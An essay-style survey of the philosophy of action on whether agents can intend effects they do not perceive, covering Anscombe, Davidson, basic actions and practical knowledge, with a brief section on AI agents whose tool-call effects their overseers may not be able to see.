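# Intending effects one does not perceive, and how far AI agents' actions should be observable

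## What it is to act, to intend and to perceive an effect

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and what it is to do something on purpose. One of its questions is whether a person can intend an effect she does not perceive. An effect is any event or state that an action brings about, whether immediately and nearby or years later in another country.

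A woman posts a letter to a friend abroad. Soon afterwards the two lose touch, and she never learns that the letter reached the friend's house a week later. Did she intend the letter to arrive? Did she bring about its arrival intentionally? Did she know that she was doing so? Did she perceive its arrival?

Only the last of these has an easy answer, which is no. That answer doesn't settle the others, and the first two are also separate questions. If the letter had been lost in a sorting office, the woman would still have intended its arrival but would not have brought it about. An effect can also come about by a route so odd that people hesitate to call it intentional, even though the agent wanted it and caused it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of his papers from 1963 onward, describes a gunman whose shot misses his victim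 but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman intended the death and his shot caused it, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed the man intentionally.

Philosophers call this problem causal deviance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out several remedies. One requires effects beyond the body to come about roughly as the agent planned. Another requires the bodily movement itself to stay sensitive to information about what needs doing. This second remedy applies to the letter at the postbox, where the woman watches the slot and adjusts her hand to it. Once the envelope drops, nothing she does adjusts its course, and whether she gets it to her friend intentionally can depend only on how well its route matches her plan.

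### Three forms of intention

The modern discussion starts from *Intention*, a short book by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), which divides the subject into intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. On Monday the woman has an intention for the future, because she intends to write to her friend at the weekend though she has not yet bought any paper. On Saturday she copies out the address with the intention of getting the letter to her friend. She also copies it out intentionally, not in her sleep or by a slip of the pen. An effect such as the letter's arrival is usually part of the intention with which someone acts, since it is what she is acting for.

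Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" simply has three meanings. Most later writers agree and try to explain two of its uses in terms of the third, but they disagree about which use is basic. Davidson changed his mind. In his first paper he took acting with an intention as basic, and assumed that intending to do something later would then be simple to understand. He later found it the hardest of the three, and came to treat it as the notion on which the others depend. He changed his view because of what he called pure intending. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything towards it. There is no action for this intention to be a feature of, so it seems to be a state of mind in its own right. If so, the same state could also be present when the person does pick up a hammer.

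According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most philosophers have followed Davidson in this. Some who follow Anscombe disagree. On the simplest version of their view, a person who intends to do something is already in the course of doing it, however little of it she has done. They point out that ordinary grammar allows "she is crossing the road" to be true of someone whom a car hits at the kerb. In the same way, "she is sending her friend the news" can be true while the letter sits in a van that will never reach the airport.

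Davidson's followers would say that during the week the letter is in the post, the woman has an attitude towards an event she no longer controls. Their opponents would say she is still getting the letter to her friend, even while she is asleep. The second description is harder to apply if she copied out an old address, because it is unclear whether she is still getting the letter there. The same difficulty arises in the encyclopedia's example of a person who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. It seems that only the intention connects what he is doing with a result he can no longer achieve. That favours treating intention as a state of mind, although the entry leaves the question open.

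### One action under many descriptions

A single action has many true descriptions, and the person doing it may know some of them and not others. Anscombe's example, reprinted in *Anscombe’s Intention* on the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life teaching site, is a man sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and producing a great deal of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

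Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which a certain question "Why?" applies, one that asks for the agent's reason for acting and not for evidence that the thing will happen. The question does not apply if the agent answers, "I was not aware I was doing that." For example, a man sawing a plank can explain that he is making a shelf, but if asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can only say that he did not know it was Smith's. His action is therefore intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". This part of Anscombe's account gave rise to what later writers dispute as the knowledge condition, the claim that an agent does something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it.

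In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts these as four descriptions of one action. He also uses the example of Hamlet, who intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although Polonius is the man behind the curtain. If there were a class of intentional actions, this killing would have to be both inside and outside it. It is therefore better to ask whether an action was intentional under a particular description.

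Davidson used the same idea to define an action as something a person does intentionally under at least one description. If an officer torpedoes and sinks the Bismarck, thinking it is the Tirpitz, sinking the Bismarck is his action because he meant to sink the ship in front of him. A man who spills coffee, thinking it is tea, also acts if he meant to empty the cup. But if somebody jogs his arm and makes him spill it, the spill is not his action, because he did nothing intentionally.

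The woman at the postbox drops an envelope through a slot, posts a letter, writes to her friend, adds a few grams to a mailbag and gets some news to another country. She clearly posts the letter intentionally. The description "getting the news to her friend" is more doubtful, because it becomes true of what she did only through something that happens a week later and far away. Neither she nor a bystander watching her every movement could tell at the postbox whether it would turn out to be true. It is also unclear whether this description refers to the same few seconds at the postbox or to a longer event. That depends on how far an action extends beyond the agent's basic actions, which are the things she does directly rather than by doing something else.

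### Intended effects and foreseen effects

An agent can expect an effect without intending it. She intends an effect if she acts in order to bring it about, as an end or as a means to an end. If she expects the effect but does not act in order to bring it about, she only foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual illustration, which contrasts two wartime pilots. One bombs a town in order to kill civilians and so break the enemy's will to fight. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. Both may be equally certain of the same number of deaths, but only the first intends them, since they are his means of breaking the enemy's will.

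This distinction does not fully settle what a person does intentionally. Anscombe imagined a man pumping water into the tank of a house after someone else has poisoned the supply. Suppose he knows about the poison but is only doing his job and does not care what happens to the household. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention treats such a paid pumper as poisoning the people in the house intentionally, though he neither intends nor wants the harm. Anscombe held that the answer "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping" falls outside the range of answers by which she had defined intentional action, but she doubted that a man can fix his intentions just by announcing them. So there is a gap between intending an effect and bringing it about intentionally, and philosophers disagree about how wide it is.

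Moral judgement widens the disagreement. People are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it, a finding that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect credits to Joshua Knobe's experiments. The entry gives the example of someone who steers a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman, either to save five others or to spare a rare wildflower. The workman's death is no more a means in one case than in the other, yet many people would say that the driver who spares the flower intends the death. This is a reason to begin with harmless cases. Nobody disapproves of a letter reaching a friend, so judgements about what the woman at the postbox intends are less likely to depend on what people think of her character.

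### Perceiving an effect and knowing of it

To perceive an effect is to see, hear or otherwise sense it. The woman would have perceived the letter's arrival if she had been standing in her friend's hall. She could also have learned of it from a reply, without perceiving it. Even without a reply, she may believe, correctly, that the letter arrived, because the post is usually reliable. Whether that belief amounts to knowledge depends on how good her grounds are, so she may believe that the letter arrived without knowing it.

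Predicting an effect also differs from intending it, even when the words are the same. A clerk who reads the address and checks a timetable can say "it will be there by Thursday", and so can the woman. The clerk is estimating what will happen. The woman may be doing that too, or she may be stating what she means to bring about. Anscombe drew the distinction by looking at how each speaker would justify the remark, rather than by appealing to a supposedly shared intuition or to introspection, which she thought useless here. The clerk gives evidence that the letter will arrive. The woman, if she is expressing an intention, gives a reason for wanting it there, such as her friend's birthday on Friday. The two remarks can also go wrong in different ways. If the letter is late, the clerk's estimate was mistaken, but the woman may have been right about what she intended and only failed to bring it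 about. If she had never meant to post it, she would have been lying.

A case near the end of Anscombe's book most clearly distinguishes knowledge from perception. In it, a man directs a building project without seeing it. Anscombe considered the idea that he knows what is being done because he is ordering it, but immediately asked what that knowledge amounts to if nobody carries out his orders. The woman depends on postal workers much as he depends on builders. Philosophers disagree about how much she must believe about the postal workers to intend the letter's arrival and not merely hope for it.

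It also matters why an effect goes unperceived. Sometimes it is by chance, as when a man flips a switch and turns away before the lamp comes on. Sometimes the effect is hidden at first but can be inspected later, as with a typist's carbon copies, which lie beneath the top sheet until she lifts it. Sometimes the agent can never perceive the effect. Davidson mentions a man who writes a will to provide for his children. The main effect of the will comes after his death, when his children can perceive it but he cannot. "Never perceivable" therefore describes an effect in relation to a particular agent, with that agent's senses and lifespan.

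The letter could fall under any of these headings. If the woman misses her friend's reply because she has moved house, she fails to learn of the letter's arrival only by chance. If she visits ten years later and finds the letter in a drawer, she sees that it arrived. If she dies on the night she posts it, she could never have perceived its arrival. Yet what she did and had in mind at the postbox may be the same in all three cases. Anyone who holds that an agent can intend only what she perceives must say either that the woman's intention differs between the cases or that she did not intend the arrival in any. A weaker requirement, that she could have checked, would divide the cases differently, because she could have checked if she missed the reply but not if she died that night.

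### AI agents and their overseers

An effect of an AI agent's action can be hidden from the agent but visible to its overseer, or the reverse. Effects the agent can't perceive raise a question about what it can intend, and effects the overseer can't perceive raise a question about what anyone can check or put right. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with limited human direction. A tool call is a request by the agent that other software do something, such as run a command or send a message. An overseer is a person, an organisation or an automated monitor responsible for checking what the agent does. Suppose an AI agent has to tell a supplier about a changed order. It makes a tool call, the mail software reports that it has accepted the message, and the task ends. The agent receives no information about whether the supplier read the message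 or shipped the right parts. It is in a similar position to the woman at the postbox, but it is also disputable whether such a system intends anything. The overseer may have a record of the tool call but no view of the supplier's warehouse, or may see the wrong parts arrive but be unable to trace them to the call.

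## Basic actions and how far an action reaches

A man moves a stone by pushing against it, and he pushes against it by straightening his arms. He doesn't seem to straighten his arms by doing anything else. In papers from the 1960s, the American philosopher Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" for something an agent does, but not by doing something else. Posting a letter is not a basic action, because someone posts it by letting go of it over the slot, though letting go of it probably is basic.

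Looking back on the idea in *Action, Knowledge, and Representation*, Danto wrote that it was meant to help reunite minds with bodies. If a woman can simply open her hand, she is not a mind that has to operate it from outside, as a driver operates a crane.

### Why something must be basic

If people could do things only by doing other things, nobody could ever begin. To post the letter, the woman would first have to do something else, and something else before that, with no first step. Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, treats this as a point about future action, concerning someone who has decided what she wants but has not yet moved.

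In *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, Small (2018) restates the argument in terms of knowing how to do things. A Gibson is a Martini with a cocktail onion in it, so someone who knows this recipe can use it only if she can also mix a Martini. If she knows how to do that only from another recipe, she must be able to carry out its steps too. An endless supply of recipes would not help her, because she could use each one only if she could use the next. She must therefore have some know-how she can use directly, and a basic action is what she does when she uses it.

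The argument shows that some actions must be basic, but not which ones. Danto described finding them by "logical erasure", striking out everything that people do by doing something else. He and Davidson thought that only bodily movements, such as raising an arm or clenching a fist, would remain. Hornsby and others also count exercises of skill, such as signing one's name or playing a scale. Both camps can agree that the same action may be basic on one occasion and not on another. A person usually raises her right arm directly, but she can also lift it with her left.

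Small quotes the philosopher Kieran Setiya on a pianist who once had to think about where to put her fingers and now just plays C sharp. She may no longer know how her fingers are moving. So an agent can be unaware of what her own hands are doing, as well as of what happens a week later in another country.

### Lavin's challenge

Lavin (2012), in *Must There Be Basic Action?*, thinks that this picture leaves the agent out of her own action. He is criticizing the causal theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes as the standard theory. It holds that an action is intentional because the agent's mental states and events cause it in the right way. On Lavin's reading, causal theorists need basic actions to separate the agent's reasoning about means and ends from a bodily event that runs its course without any further reasoning of hers. He compares her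 to Marx's non-worker, whose ideas other people carry out on the factory floor, because she hands the job over to another power and at best watches it getting done.

Lavin builds on an argument by Michael Thompson, who imagines pushing a stone along a path. If he is intentionally pushing it to the far end, it is hard to deny that he is also intentionally pushing it to the midpoint, and doing so because he is pushing it to the end. The same holds for the first quarter, the first eighth and so on. If every intentional action begins with a smaller one that the agent performs for the sake of the whole, no action is basic. Small points out that the argument also applies when nothing moves. A man who waits from noon for the 12:07 bus also waits until 12:02, and he does that because he is waiting for the bus.

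Setiya replies that the man with the stone foresees that it will pass through the midpoint, but doesn't care whether it does and isn't trying to get it there. Hornsby replies that Thompson has mistaken stretches of activity for separate actions. Someone can stop a film of a man buttering toast at any frame, but the man is buttering toast the whole time, not intentionally doing a different thing at each frame. Small finds it odd to treat an agent's path through space as a side effect, like the bang of a gun. A silencer can remove the bang, but the agent can't reach the end of the path without crossing the ground in between.

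These replies seem right about arbitrary points on the path, which the man may be unable to pick out. But they do not answer Lavin's complaint, since they leave it unclear how the agent is related to her basic action while it is under way. Lavin accepts that people must have some know-how they can use directly. But he holds that any action that uses it contains means and ends, because a skier who turns left has to turn somewhere in particular and chooses a course down the slope. Small's objection is that this makes the means depend entirely on the surroundings, so that walking, running and skiing between the same two trees would be no different for the person doing them.

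Small proposes that a skill does have parts, but that they make sense only within the skill. Buttering bread is part of making a cheese and pickle sandwich, but anyone can learn it without thinking about sandwiches, whereas a skier can properly grasp the sudden leg extension in a short parallel turn only as part of the turn. A beginner assembles the turn from instructions, and it looks stilted. An expert doesn't have to work out how to make it, so her turn is basic in the sense that the regress argument requires. She still knows what her legs are doing, and can exaggerate the swing to teach a friend or deliberately put her weight on the wrong ski to fall and let him win a race.

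Her ability to do these things is good evidence that she knows the parts of her turn, but weaker evidence that she uses them as means every time she turns without thinking. Small answers that the practice of skiing determines what a short parallel turn consists of, so anyone who really makes one does so by those means. This is less convincing for raising an arm, since there is no practice of arm-raising. Small treats arm-raising as something we abstract from reaching, waving and other things people learn to do. If he is right that skills come first, even basic actions may extend beyond the body, because nobody can make a ski turn without skis and a slope.

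### The switch and the prowler

Davidson's 1971 paper "Agency" holds that an action extends no further than the movement of the agent's body. On this view, a man who alerts a prowler by turning on a light has finished acting once his finger has moved the switch. What happens afterwards only gives us new ways to describe that movement. Similarly, we can describe a birth in Kentucky in 1809 as the birth of an American president because of an election half a century later, without supposing that the birth went on until then.

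Not everything a person does by doing something else fits this pattern. Thompson's example is breaking an egg to make an omelette. Breaking the egg is only part of making the omelette, so it can't be the same action under another description. Hornsby makes a similar point about a woman who gets up from her chair to turn on a light. While she is getting up, she is already turning on the light, but getting up is only part of what she will have done when the light is on.

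Davidson's view also has the awkward consequence that the woman finished getting the news to her friend when she posted the letter, a week before the friend had any news, because it counts the two as the same action. Davidson's defenders can say that her action was over but that nobody could yet truly describe it as getting the news to her friend.

### The will, the body and the material

In *The Province of Human Agency*, Ford (2018) distinguishes three views of what agency is a power to do. Volitionalists say that an agent affects only her own will, and that even the movement of her body is a consequence. Corporealists, who include Davidson, say that she moves her body, and that the consequences begin with the first object she touches. Materialists, who include Ford, say that her action extends to the material she is working on, such as an apple she is peeling with a knife.

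Volitionalists can begin from Davidson's slogan, "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature." In *Action and Trying*, McGinn tests it with the case of a paralyzed patient whose physiotherapist asks him to try to move his arm. He tries, but the arm doesn't move. His body is part of nature, and his attempt fails because of it, just as it would if he tried to lift a weight that was too heavy. McGinn asks whether it is more accurate to say that we never do more than try.

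Corporealists reply that this brings back a dualism of mind and body, with an agent who issues instructions and waits to see what her limbs will do. A healthy woman who opens her hand isn't waiting for anything. She also seems to act only as far as her body, and merely to watch what happens beyond it. In an example of Small's, someone slams a hand on a table and then sees in horror that the blow has set off a row of dominoes that a friend had set up. He knocked the dominoes down, but he is as much a spectator of their fall as the friend is, whereas he was not a spectator of the slam. *Are actions bodily movements?* (2021), a recent defence of corporealism, admits that the view has lost adherents since the last century but argues that its earlier proponents overlooked the feature of actions that most supports it.

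The best evidence for materialism comes from ordinary activities. Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, quotes a passage in which Frederick Stoutland denies that hammering and skiing consist of bodily movements plus the events they cause. People can walk only on a surface, which also acts on them, so someone who made the same leg movements while hanging from a rope would not be walking.

Ford argues that corporealism has the weaknesses of both its rivals and the strengths of neither. Tschögl's *Three Fronts of Intentional Action* explains how Ford turns the charge of dualism back on the corporealists. If drawing a sharp line between the will and the moving hand is a mistake, drawing one between the hand and the apple looks like the same mistake. A corporealist might say that peeling the apple depends on its not slipping, but a volitionalist can answer that moving the hand depends on its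 not being paralysed. Ford concludes that the only real choice is between the will and the material.

In *Responses*, Helen Steward (2013) had already replied to an earlier paper in which Ford counted her among the corporealists. She accepts that whenever an animal acts, it moves or changes its body, but she does not accept that agency is by definition the power to do so. Similarly, defining vision as the power to turn light into nerve signals would rule out sight in a creature without nerves. If people could shift tables at will whenever the wind was in the east, that would be agency too. Ford's argument may therefore defeat the definition but not the claim that animals move or change their bodies whenever they act.

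Steward also thinks materialism is too narrow. Ford suggested that a man adrift in outer space, able only to blink or raise an arm, does not deserve to count as an agent. Steward thinks he is an agent, though a very limited one. She adds that it is hard to say what material a person works on when she calculates or makes a decision. These are good objections to materialism as a definition of all agency, but they don't show that it is wrong about peeling an apple. Someone could hold that peeling works on a material even if calculating doesn't.

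Tschögl objects that Ford explains why an action extends beyond the body but has no principled way of saying where it ends. Ford must separate an action from its later consequences and say which unintended aspects of the action belong to the agent. His rivals face these problems too, but they at least offer a definite boundary, and separating an action from its consequences gets harder the further the action reaches.

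### Where an unperceived effect belongs

Neither volitionalists nor corporealists draw the boundary of an action according to what the agent perceives. For a volitionalist, the opening of the woman's hand and the letter's arrival are both consequences of what she did, though she perceives only the first. For a corporealist, her hand's movement is part of the action, but the envelope's drop into the slot and the letter's arrival are not, even though she watches the envelope drop.

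Materialism is harder to apply. Ford says an action can extend to "whatever it is—whatever material—one changes intentionally". The woman intentionally moves the envelope as far as the slot. Whether her action continues to her friend's house depends on whether she gets the letter there intentionally. We have to know that before we can apply Ford's formula, so we can't use the formula to find out.

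Contact doesn't give a better stopping place. The person peeling the apple touches the knife and not the flesh under the skin, so contact through a tool has to count. Contact with the lamp through a switch and its wiring would then count too, as would contact with the friend's door through a series of vans and sorting machines. Guidance is more promising, though it may end some actions too early. The peeler corrects the blade as it goes round, and a skier adjusts to the snow, but the woman can't adjust anything once she has let go of the letter. If actions stop where guidance stops, her action stops at the slot. But a boy who throws a stone at a window stops guiding it when it leaves his hand, and breaking the window seems to be as much his doing as gripping the stone was.

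Guidance also differs from perception. The man at the table sees every domino fall but guides none of them, and a pianist controls what she plays without knowing how her fingers are moving.

Where an action ends does not determine what the agent intends. Hornsby describes a runner, Dawn, who decides to run until she is out of breath and happens to cover a mile. The whole mile is her own running, but she never intended to run a mile. Conversely, a corporealist places the letter's arrival outside the woman's action, even though she posted the letter so that it would arrive. Similarly, a typist may press hard on the keys to make carbon copies she can't see.

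Davidson's example shows the same thing if we change one detail. Suppose the man has noticed the prowler and flips the switch to scare him off. His finger moves as before, the lamp comes on and the prowler is frightened. Davidson would still locate the action in the movement of the man's body, but the man now intends an effect he previously did not know about. On Ford's view, his action may now reach as far as the prowler, but only because he is already acting to frighten him. He would have the same intention if he turned away before the prowler ran, or if the bulb had blown and the room stayed dark.

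## Anscombe's claim that agents know what they are doing without observation

A man who alerts a prowler by flipping a switch doesn't do so intentionally if he hasn't noticed the prowler. If he is also tapping his foot without noticing, he isn't tapping it intentionally either. If someone asked him why he was tapping, he would give no reason and say only "I didn't know I was." Anscombe's knowledge condition is based on such cases. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) states that if S is doing A intentionally, S knows that she is doing A.

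Knowing that one is doing something does not make it intentional, since a man sawing a plank may know that he is making a squeaky noise without making it intentionally. Anscombe's claim is also about acting intentionally, not about intending, so it doesn't apply to a woman who on Monday only intends to write to her friend at the weekend.

Anscombe holds that people know their intentional actions "without observation", so knowing that one is doing something is not enough to make it intentional. She describes a pedestrian who notices, while crossing a road, that he is operating the traffic lights. He knows he is doing it only because he has noticed, and he has no reason to offer for it. In another of her examples, a woman opening a window can say so at once to somebody who hears her moving about. But if the pane throws a spot of light on the wall, she has to see the spot or hear about it before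 she can work out that she is causing it.

Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, traces the idea of knowledge without observation to Ludwig Wittgenstein, Anscombe's mentor, who was interested in how people know the position of their own limbs. A woman can usually say whether her knee is bent without looking at it. She can also know in this way about things she doesn't do on purpose. If she jumps at a bang, she can say without investigating what made her jump. So Anscombe claims that people know all their intentional actions in this way, but not that everything they know in this way is intentional.

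### The yellow wall

Anscombe's claim is plausible for an action like bending a knee, but much less so for one like painting a wall. In section 28 of *Intention*, she raises the case of a man who is intentionally painting a wall yellow. It seems he has to look at the wall to know that it is turning yellow.

Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, sets out the difficulty. Painting a wall yellow requires changing the wall, and often the painter can tell only by looking that it is changing as he wants. It seems to follow that he can often tell only by looking what he is intentionally doing. The same reasoning applies to chopping an onion or lifting a box.

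In section 29, Anscombe argues that the painter's knowledge cannot be divided into knowing without looking what he is doing and finding out by looking what is happening to the wall. Opening a window is just making certain movements that result in the window opening, so to know that one is opening it is to know that this is happening. She sums this up as "I do what happens". The painter and a friend watching him therefore know the same event, under the same description, in different ways.

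People often know one fact in several ways, such as from memory and from what others tell them, so it may not be obvious why this is a problem. Özaltun explains that the painter's knowledge isn't supposed to depend on anyone's observation, including his own. Yet it concerns a wall some distance from his body, and he seems able to get information about the wall only through observation.

Anscombe also rejects the idea that a person is intentionally doing whatever he thinks he is doing. Schwenkler gives the example of a painter who is trying to paint a wall yellow but has picked up white paint by mistake. The painter is doing some of the things that painting the wall yellow would involve, but he isn't painting it yellow, however confident he is that he is.

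### The building the director cannot see

Anscombe returns to the problem in section 45, after a long discussion of practical reasoning. She imagines a man who directs a building project purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting reports from the site. His imagination, which she calls superhuman, takes the place of the perception that a director would ordinarily use.

An ordinary director checks that the foundations are in before he orders the walls. Anscombe's director has to keep the state of the whole site in mind and work out from that what his workmen should do next. Anscombe contrasts him with somebody merely considering how such a thing might be done, who can leave many points open, whereas the director "must settle everything in a right order". His orders are for a particular house at a particular stage of its construction. As Özaltun points out, someone may talk informatively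 about the roof, then the doors, then the foundations, but nobody could build a house by following the talk.

Anscombe calls the director's knowledge practical knowledge. In a phrase she takes from Thomas Aquinas, it is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge, the ordinary factual kind, comes from the things known. Campbell illustrates the difference in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*. She knows that the pangolin is endangered because it is endangered, but she is intentionally drinking her coffee partly because she knows that she is drinking it. If she were unaware of drinking it, she would not be drinking it intentionally.

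Commentators disagree about what Anscombe means by "cause". Campbell thinks she means a formal cause, something that makes the activity the kind it is. The chapter *Practical Knowledge*, from a book on *Intention*, argues that she also means an efficient cause, something that makes the activity happen. The director's knowledge seems to fit both descriptions. His plan makes the work the building of this particular house, and the workmen lay bricks because he tells them to.

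Anscombe says that the director knows, first and foremost, what the house is like, which a passer-by could find out by looking. She considers the objection that the most he can say is that the house is like this if his workmen have obeyed him. She answers that this would put him on a level with a man who says that things are as he imagines them, provided that what he imagines is true. Özaltun explains that such a man has no effect on what he imagines and is right only by luck. The director is right because he had the house built that way.

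Anscombe gives a simpler example, in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She asks whether she should say "this is what I am writing, if my intention is getting executed", or just "this is what I am writing". The plain statement does seem right, but writing a few words in chalk rarely goes wrong, and she can feel the board. It is less clear that a man who depends on a crew of builders can leave out the "if".

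In section 48 Anscombe concedes that the case of the director is "a very improbable one". Özaltun doesn't think this weakens it, because Anscombe isn't suggesting that anybody could really build a house this way. Anscombe is taking away everything that people need in order to act, such as eyes and hands, to find out what makes someone the agent. The workmen carry the doors, but the director is the one building the house, because he decides what they do and in what order. In the same section Anscombe says that any operation involves two knowledges: the account a person could give of what she is doing without appealing to observation, and an account of exactly what is happening at a given moment to the material she is working on. An ordinary builder has both, while the director has only the first.

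### Whether his knowledge reaches the house

Workmen sometimes disobey, and the chalk might have left no mark on the board. Section 45 continues with the remark that Anscombe's knowledge would have been the same even if this had happened, followed by the question of how it can then be knowledge of what does happen. Interpreters disagree about whether Anscombe is speaking for herself in the remark. Judith Jarvis, in a 1959 review, took it that she was. On that reading, practical knowledge may seem not to depend on the facts at all.

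Özaltun attributes the remark to an imaginary objector, like those in Wittgenstein's writings, who starts from truisms and then slips in a false claim, here that the knowledge would have been the same. If the chalk left no mark, Anscombe wrote nothing, so she could not have known that she had written something. On this reading, she is mocking the objector when she says that it would be "a funny sort of knowledge" whose object was not the case.

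People can fail to know something without misjudging it, which the objector overlooks. Anscombe borrows a remark from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus that the mistake may be in the performance and not in the judgment. Her best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the shopping, the detective should correct the record, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong things and changing the list won't fix that. Similarly, a man may say "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. What he says is false, so he doesn't know what he is doing, but his mistake is in the pressing. A director whose workmen put the windows in the wrong wall also fails to know what the house is like, though he hasn't misread any evidence.

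Many later writers accept a weaker version of the knowledge condition, on which the agent's special knowledge does not include the fact that the house is being built. Paul Grice and Sarah Paul limit it to what the agent intends, and Brian O'Shaughnessy to what the agent is trying to do. These views are attractive because the director can know what he intends whether or not anybody is obeying him. On Paul's view, he may also come to know what he is doing, but by inferring it from his intention and his evidence that things will go as planned.

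Richard Moran's subtler version uses the example of a man walking through Manhattan who suddenly can't remember what he is doing there. The man can see Fifth Avenue and which way he is facing, but he can't find out where he was going by looking harder. Moran concludes that the agent knows without observation the descriptions under which his action is intentional, even if he needs his eyes to find out what is happening. Schwenkler replies that someone who has lost track of his purpose has, for the moment, no intentional walk to observe. The example therefore doesn't show that a man who does know where he is going has further knowledge that he couldn't get by looking.

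Özaltun objects that all these views turn the agent into a bystander. If the director knew only his intentions and had to find out separately whether a house was going up, it would be hard to see how putting it up was something he did. On Özaltun's reading, the director knows what the house is like by making it that way, and if he fails to, he doesn't know.

This is a convincing interpretation of Anscombe, who could hardly insist that "I do what happens" and also hold that the agent doesn't know what happens. Adrian Haddock thinks instead that she does speak for herself, but is referring only to a hitch in an action that is still under way. Özaltun finds this strained because it makes Anscombe reject an inference she never states.

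Producing a result isn't always enough for knowing about it. Suppose the director's crew ignores nine orders in ten but happens to carry out every order for this house. The house is as he says because he ordered it so, but it would be odd to say that he knew what it was like. Anscombe says that failure to carry out one's intentions is "necessarily the rare exception", and her claim about the director seems to require that his crew in particular rarely fail to carry out his orders.

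Campbell offers a theory of knowledge that would suit Anscombe's claim. She builds on John Hyman's view that to know a fact is to be able to use it as a reason, whereas most philosophers think that knowing something always involves believing it. She argues that a belief gives a person this ability in speculative knowledge, and an intention does so in practical knowledge. On this view, the director knows the walls are up if his intention enables him to use that fact as his reason for ordering the roof. If the walls aren't up, there is no such fact for him to use. The theory explains how he could know something without evidence for it, but it doesn't explain why his intention gives him that ability only when his crew is reliable.

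### What perception does in ordinary action

Real builders look at what they are building, and Anscombe didn't deny this. Haddock, in *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, quotes her comparison with handwriting, in which the eyes are merely an aid. She could write with her eyes shut, though perhaps not so neatly. Campbell takes the comparison to mean that sight helps a person make what she does match her judgment about what she is doing, but isn't her grounds for that judgment. If someone tells Campbell that she has picked up the wrong coffee, she puts the cup down and reaches for her own, rather than just revising her opinion and drinking on.

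Schwenkler thinks that perception must sometimes do more than this. Suppose a painter wants the wall to be a perfectly uniform yellow, which is hard even for a skilled painter. He may have to look at the paint as he applies it to know that he is succeeding, but if he is succeeding, he is surely doing so intentionally. Kieran Setiya has argued that people are entitled to believe that they are doing what they intend because they know how to do it. But a skilled painter still knows how to paint evenly on days when the paint goes on in streaks.

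Schwenkler's other example is a man steering a boat through a narrow passage in a storm. The man can't use Paul's inference, from what he intends and what usually happens, to conclude that he is on course, because he can see that conditions are bad. He has to watch where the boat is going. Schwenkler adds that anybody who knew the man's intentions and the conditions could make the same inference. On Paul's view, the man would then have special knowledge only of his intentions, not of his steering.

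Schwenkler proposes that to observe is to use the senses only to take in whatever happens. Most writers read "without observation" more broadly, as "without using the senses". O'Shaughnessy had pointed out that a conductor can't listen to his orchestra in this passive way while he is conducting. When he hears the strings come in late, he urges them on, so his listening is part of making the music. A member of the audience may hear the same notes and want them to go well, but she doesn't use what she hears to direct the players.

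On this view, knowledge is practical because of how the agent uses it, not because of where it comes from. The pedestrian knows by perception both that he is crossing the road and that he is operating the traffic lights. He changes direction if he finds that he is veering into the traffic, but he carries on if he learns that the lights aren't responding to him, because he doesn't care whether they do. Only his knowledge that he is crossing is practical, because it helps to keep him crossing.

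One of Anscombe's own examples supports Schwenkler. She imagines someone learning to keep a moving object level by working a pump handle. With practice, the agent can say exactly what he is doing to the object but not what his arm is doing, so he can't be working out the distant effect from a better knowledge of his own movements. If the task is difficult, he must watch the object, yet Anscombe holds that he knows without observation that he is keeping it level. Both claims can be true if observing something means taking it in passively.

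Campbell would resist this, because she argues that perception can take in only facts that already exist independently of it, and so can't be the basis of knowledge that causes what it understands. Schwenkler can reply that a conductor learns from the last bar how to direct the next, so his knowledge first draws on perception and then shapes the performance. This account describes ordinary skilled action better, but it gives up much of what made Anscombe's thesis striking, because it implies that the painter knows by looking that the wall is turning yellow. Schwenkler later went further in *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”*, where he still accepts that agents have practical knowledge of what they do, and describes it as thought that "aims at production", but denies that they always have it without observation.

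The director has none of the conductor's opportunities to correct what is happening. Schwenkler suggests that people in something like the director's position, who don't know how their action is turning out, can still be acting intentionally if they are ready to use any information they do get. A director who learned that the windows were in the wrong wall would order the men to move them. If he would be indifferent to such news, it is doubtful that he is intentionally putting them in the right wall, even if that is where they are.

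### Actions that cannot be corrected

A ballistic action, such as throwing a stone at a window, is one the agent can't correct once it is launched. Stout (2018), in *Ballistic Action*, starts from Anscombe's idea that an agent's knowledge of her action is bound up with the action rather than coming after it. On his account, doing something and knowing that one is doing it involve the same sensitivity, or closely related ones, so that acting intentionally is something like exercising one's knowledge of what one is doing. For example, a woman posting a letter adjusts her hand to the slot, and the sensitivity that lets her do this also lets her know that she is posting the letter.

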